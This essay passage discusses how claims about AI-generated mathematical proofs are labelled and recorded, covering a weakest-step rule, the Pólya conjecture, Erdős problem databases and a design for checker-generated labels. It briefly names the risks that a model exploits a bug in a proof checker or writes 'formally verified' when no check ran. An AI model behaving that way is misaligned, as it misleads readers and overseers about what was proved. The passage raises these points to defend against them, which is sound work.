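When a claim rests on a model's assertion, the record should also include the number of attempts. *FrontierMath Erdős*, a paper about a benchmark of open problems, quotes a complaint from Tao's 2026 lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Without the failures, readers can't work out how often the model is right, which is the main evidence for an unchecked proof. The number matters much less for a formal proof, because failed attempts don't make a valid proof less valid. It could still matter if the model used those attempts to look for a bug in the checker.

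### The weakest-step rule

Most research results combine steps with different kinds of backing. A conclusion is then no better backed than its weakest necessary step.

Suppose an AI system offers the following argument for the Riemann Hypothesis. Let λ(n) be 1 if n has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, λ(6) = 1 because 6 = 2 × 3, and λ(8) = −1 because 8 = 2 × 2 × 2. The number 1 has no prime factors, so λ(1) = 1.

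| Step | Backing |
|---|---|
| Lemma 1: if the real part of s is greater than 1, then λ(1)/1ˢ + λ(2)/2ˢ + λ(3)/3ˢ + … = ζ(2s)/ζ(s) | Formal proof |
| Lemma 2: for every n from 2 upward, λ(1) + λ(2) + … + λ(n) is at most 0 | A program tested every n up to a million |
| Lemma 3: if lemmas 1 and 2 are true, then every nontrivial zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2 | Model assertion |

For n = 2 to 8, the sums in lemma 2 are 0, −1, 0, −1, 0, −1 and −2. The program would find no exception in its million cases.

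The argument for the Riemann Hypothesis needs all three lemmas. Lemma 3 is backed only by a model's assertion, so the conclusion is too. Calling the argument "partly verified in Lean" would be accurate but misleading, because any error is likely to be in the part that wasn't checked in Lean.

Now suppose that someone proves lemma 3, which is in fact correct, in Lean. The result would be a formal proof that the Riemann Hypothesis follows from lemma 2. But the argument needs lemma 2 for every n, and the program tested only the first million. For larger n, lemma 2 is still just an assertion, so the conclusion also remains an assertion until someone proves lemma 2.

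Lemma 2 is false. George Pólya proposed it in 1919, and the smallest counterexample is n = 906,150,257, so the program could have tested the first 900 million cases without finding one.

The Riemann Hypothesis itself still has a formal proof, because the rule applies to each argument separately and Alpöge's library contains a different argument. A claim with several independent arguments can take the label of the best-supported one.

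A finite test can be enough if the argument needs only a finite range. For example, if a general proof covers every n above a million, a correct program can settle the remaining cases by checking each one. The record should therefore give both the range the program tested and the range the argument needs.

The rule gives only an upper limit. If an argument depends on ten asserted steps, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The conclusion may be true even if a step is wrong, but readers have less reason to trust the argument than any one of its steps.

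Lean's axiom report applies part of the rule automatically, but the authors of a written paper have to list the necessary steps themselves.

Justifying the sentence that people repeat also requires checking that it matches the formal statement. If only a model has compared the two, the formal statement has a formal proof, but the sentence has no better backing than a model assertion. This holds even when the proof runs to thousands of lines, because none of them checks the comparison.

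### What existing labels record

Thomas Bloom's website on Paul Erdős's mathematical problems has had to label AI-generated solutions for longer than most. Willems reports in *Erdős problems in the AI era* that its database listed 1,221 problems on 17 October 2026, of which 576 were resolved. Of those, 336 were marked as proved, and 183 of the 336 had a proof in Lean. The label "proved" alone doesn't show which route justified the claim, but a separate entry does for about 54% of the proved problems. Willems also warns that a problem's statement can be in Lean without a solution, and that the database may list a Lean solution before anyone updates the problem's status.

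A one-word status has limits even when everyone agrees about the mathematics. Bloom (2026) calls it a "sometimes somewhat arbitrary" summary of the fuller description on the site. For example, if someone proves a statement for all large whole numbers, whether the problem counts as solved can be a matter of taste. The project also offers guidance on raising confidence in an AI-generated proof, and Tao recommends much of it for other problems.

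*Formal Conjectures* has two separate labels. One gives the category, such as "research open" or "research solved", and the other links to a formal proof if there is one. They are separate because "research solved" includes problems with only an informal solution, as Google DeepMind's *Ways to contribute* explains. Of the 2,923 statements in that category, 1,234 (42%) have a formal proof. The second label also shows whether the proof is of the exact statement in the collection or of an equivalent statement elsewhere. If it is of an equivalent statement, readers have to trust that the two statements are equivalent.

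A problem can be counted as "solved" for different reasons. In one project's set of 100 open problems, 17 have been reclassified as solved since the set was fixed. Thirteen have a formal proof, one followed from the solution of a related conjecture, and three were found to have already been settled in the literature.

The collection's greatest advantage is that people usually write and review its statements before anyone claims a proof. *Formal Conjectures* reports that formal proofs of its existing statements confirmed two major results that mathematicians had announced informally: a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when polynomial maps have polynomial inverses, and a solution to the Hopf problem, which asks whether a six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure. OpenAI's Lean theorem for Navier–Stokes also uses the collection's statement, changing only the imports,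 labels, namespace and notation. This is good evidence that OpenAI's model didn't prove an easier statement instead.

An existing statement can still be wrong or change later. When Alexeev used the AI system Aristotle to solve Erdős Problem 124, the Lean statement had an unintended extra hypothesis, but the proof didn't need it. Attempts to formalize Problem 978 showed that the original question lacked several conditions, and its wording changed. A reader who saw only the label "Problem 978: solved" wouldn't know which version was solved.

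The challenge file that a reader writes for comparator avoids this problem because it contains the exact target. According to Lean, the reader also supplies a settings file that specifies the theorem's name, the permitted axioms, and whether to run nanoda as well as Lean's kernel. These two files and comparator's result contain much of what a record should include.

In the December discussion, Rute called for challenge files for many open problems and argued that the Lean community had no clear notion of correctness for proofs by AI systems or by people determined to be right. He wouldn't ban added axioms, since a proof may depend on an earlier result that is too hard to formalize, but he thinks each added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. In *Checking large AI generated projects*, Rute (2025) had suggested extracting a project's main theorem and the definitions it depends on into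 a small template. A person reads the template, and software rechecks the full project and compares it with the template. The person can then skip the proofs, which make up most of the code.

Timothy Chow objected that this works much better for famous conjectures than for an ordinary lemma in a preprint, where an average referee would struggle to confirm that the Lean theorem matches the one in the text, even with a cooperative author. Elliot Glazer made a similar point about papers that leave a technical lemma to Lean, saying that the best advice for a confused referee is probably to consult a Lean expert. The Lean community's guide requires an expert to confirm the statement of any theorem that Mathlib doesn't already state. That is sensible, but checking the Lean theorems in OpenAI's October release this way would take a lot of experts.

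The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published on 2 June 2026 and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, asks authors to disclose in a section of each paper the AI models, proof assistants and other software they used. It also asks for formal proofs where feasible and appropriate, and states that authors alone remain responsible for correctness. It suggests that professional organizations could require formal verification "when appropriate", human descriptions of central arguments, or outside review before submission. It notes that many journals and publishers already have disclosure guidelines.

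A list of tools doesn't show which tool backs which theorem. Authors could truthfully disclose that they used Lean even if Lean had checked only a minor lemma. Similarly, some of OpenAI's papers come with code that omits the main theorem. The declaration doesn't specify the form of the disclosure, so authors could meet its request with one record for each main result.

| Practice | What it records | What a reader may still need to find out |
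|---|---|---|
| Erdős problems database | The problem's status and whether it has a Lean solution | Which version of the problem the solution covers, and who checked it if there is no Lean proof |
| *Formal Conjectures* | The exact statement, its category, and a link to any formal proof | Whether the statement is faithful |
| Comparator's files and result | The exact target, the permitted axioms, and the kernels that ran | Whether the target expresses the claim |
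| FrontierMath Erdős (Epoch AI) | For Epoch's own attempts, the model, the date, and any published Lean proof and transcript | Who compared the Lean statement with the problem |
| *Leiden Declaration* | The tools used for a paper | Which tool backs which result |

The fourth row refers to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a list of 68 Erdős problems that were open in August. By late October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of them. The transcripts preserve the full attempt, including any code the model ran, so a reader can check whether the model ran a test described in its output.

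### Generating the label from the checker's output

If people or models fill in records by hand, the records will contain mistakes and false reports of checks. Software can fill in most of the fields directly:

1. A person or a trusted library supplies the statement and the list of permitted axioms before the model submits a proof.
2. The checker runs where the model can't change its files or its output.
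3. A separate program reads the checker's result and fills in the route, versions and axioms. If the checker crashes or runs out of time, the program records "no result".
4. The program calculates a *hash* of the statement, the proof and the settings, and stores it with the record.
5. Whenever someone views the claim, the software calculates the hash again. If it has changed, the label disappears until the checker has run on the new version.

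A hash is a short string calculated from a file. The standard method, SHA-256, gives 64 characters for a file of any size. Changing a single character in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. So if an author changes "n ≤ 39" to "n ≤ 1,000" after the check, the hash in the first version's label won't match the second version.

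The hash has to cover the definitions as well as the text of the statement. *Formal Conjectures* warns that updates to Mathlib and other dependencies can change a statement's meaning even if its wording stays the same. The project's frozen releases therefore name a Lean version, which also fixes the Mathlib version, and corrections go only into the next release. For a single theorem, the program can hash the exported statement together with every definition it depends on.

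In the third step, the software should err towards withholding a label, because other people may build on a false theorem that has one. In his proposal for a standard Lean checker, Rute (2025) accepted that the tool might reject a few valid proofs it couldn't support, but wanted no false acceptances.

Glazer sketched a very simple version of such a system in the December discussion. Anyone could paste a supposed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis into a box on a website. If the proof compiled and used no extra axioms, the site would display congratulations. Otherwise, it would display the first error. Visitors couldn't change the target, and nothing they wrote about their proof would affect the result. He pointed out that the website could have bugs too, since it would have to process arbitrary text from strangers.

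A chatbot needs another safeguard, because a model can write "formally verified" in its answer whether or not a checker has run. The interface should show the label in a place where the model can't write. It should also show the claim as it appears in the record, so that readers don't mistake a genuine label for n from 0 to 39 as support for a claim about every n.

Software can't fill in the field that names who confirmed that the formal statement matches the claim. The field should start as "nobody" and change only when an identified person has compared the exact statement with the claim. If a model made the comparison, the record can name the model but should describe the result as a model's assertion.

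Developers can also test whether readers understand the labels, for example by showing them the record for the second claim in the table and asking whether anyone has checked n = 1,000. If many answer yes, the range is too easy to overlook and should move next to the word "validator".
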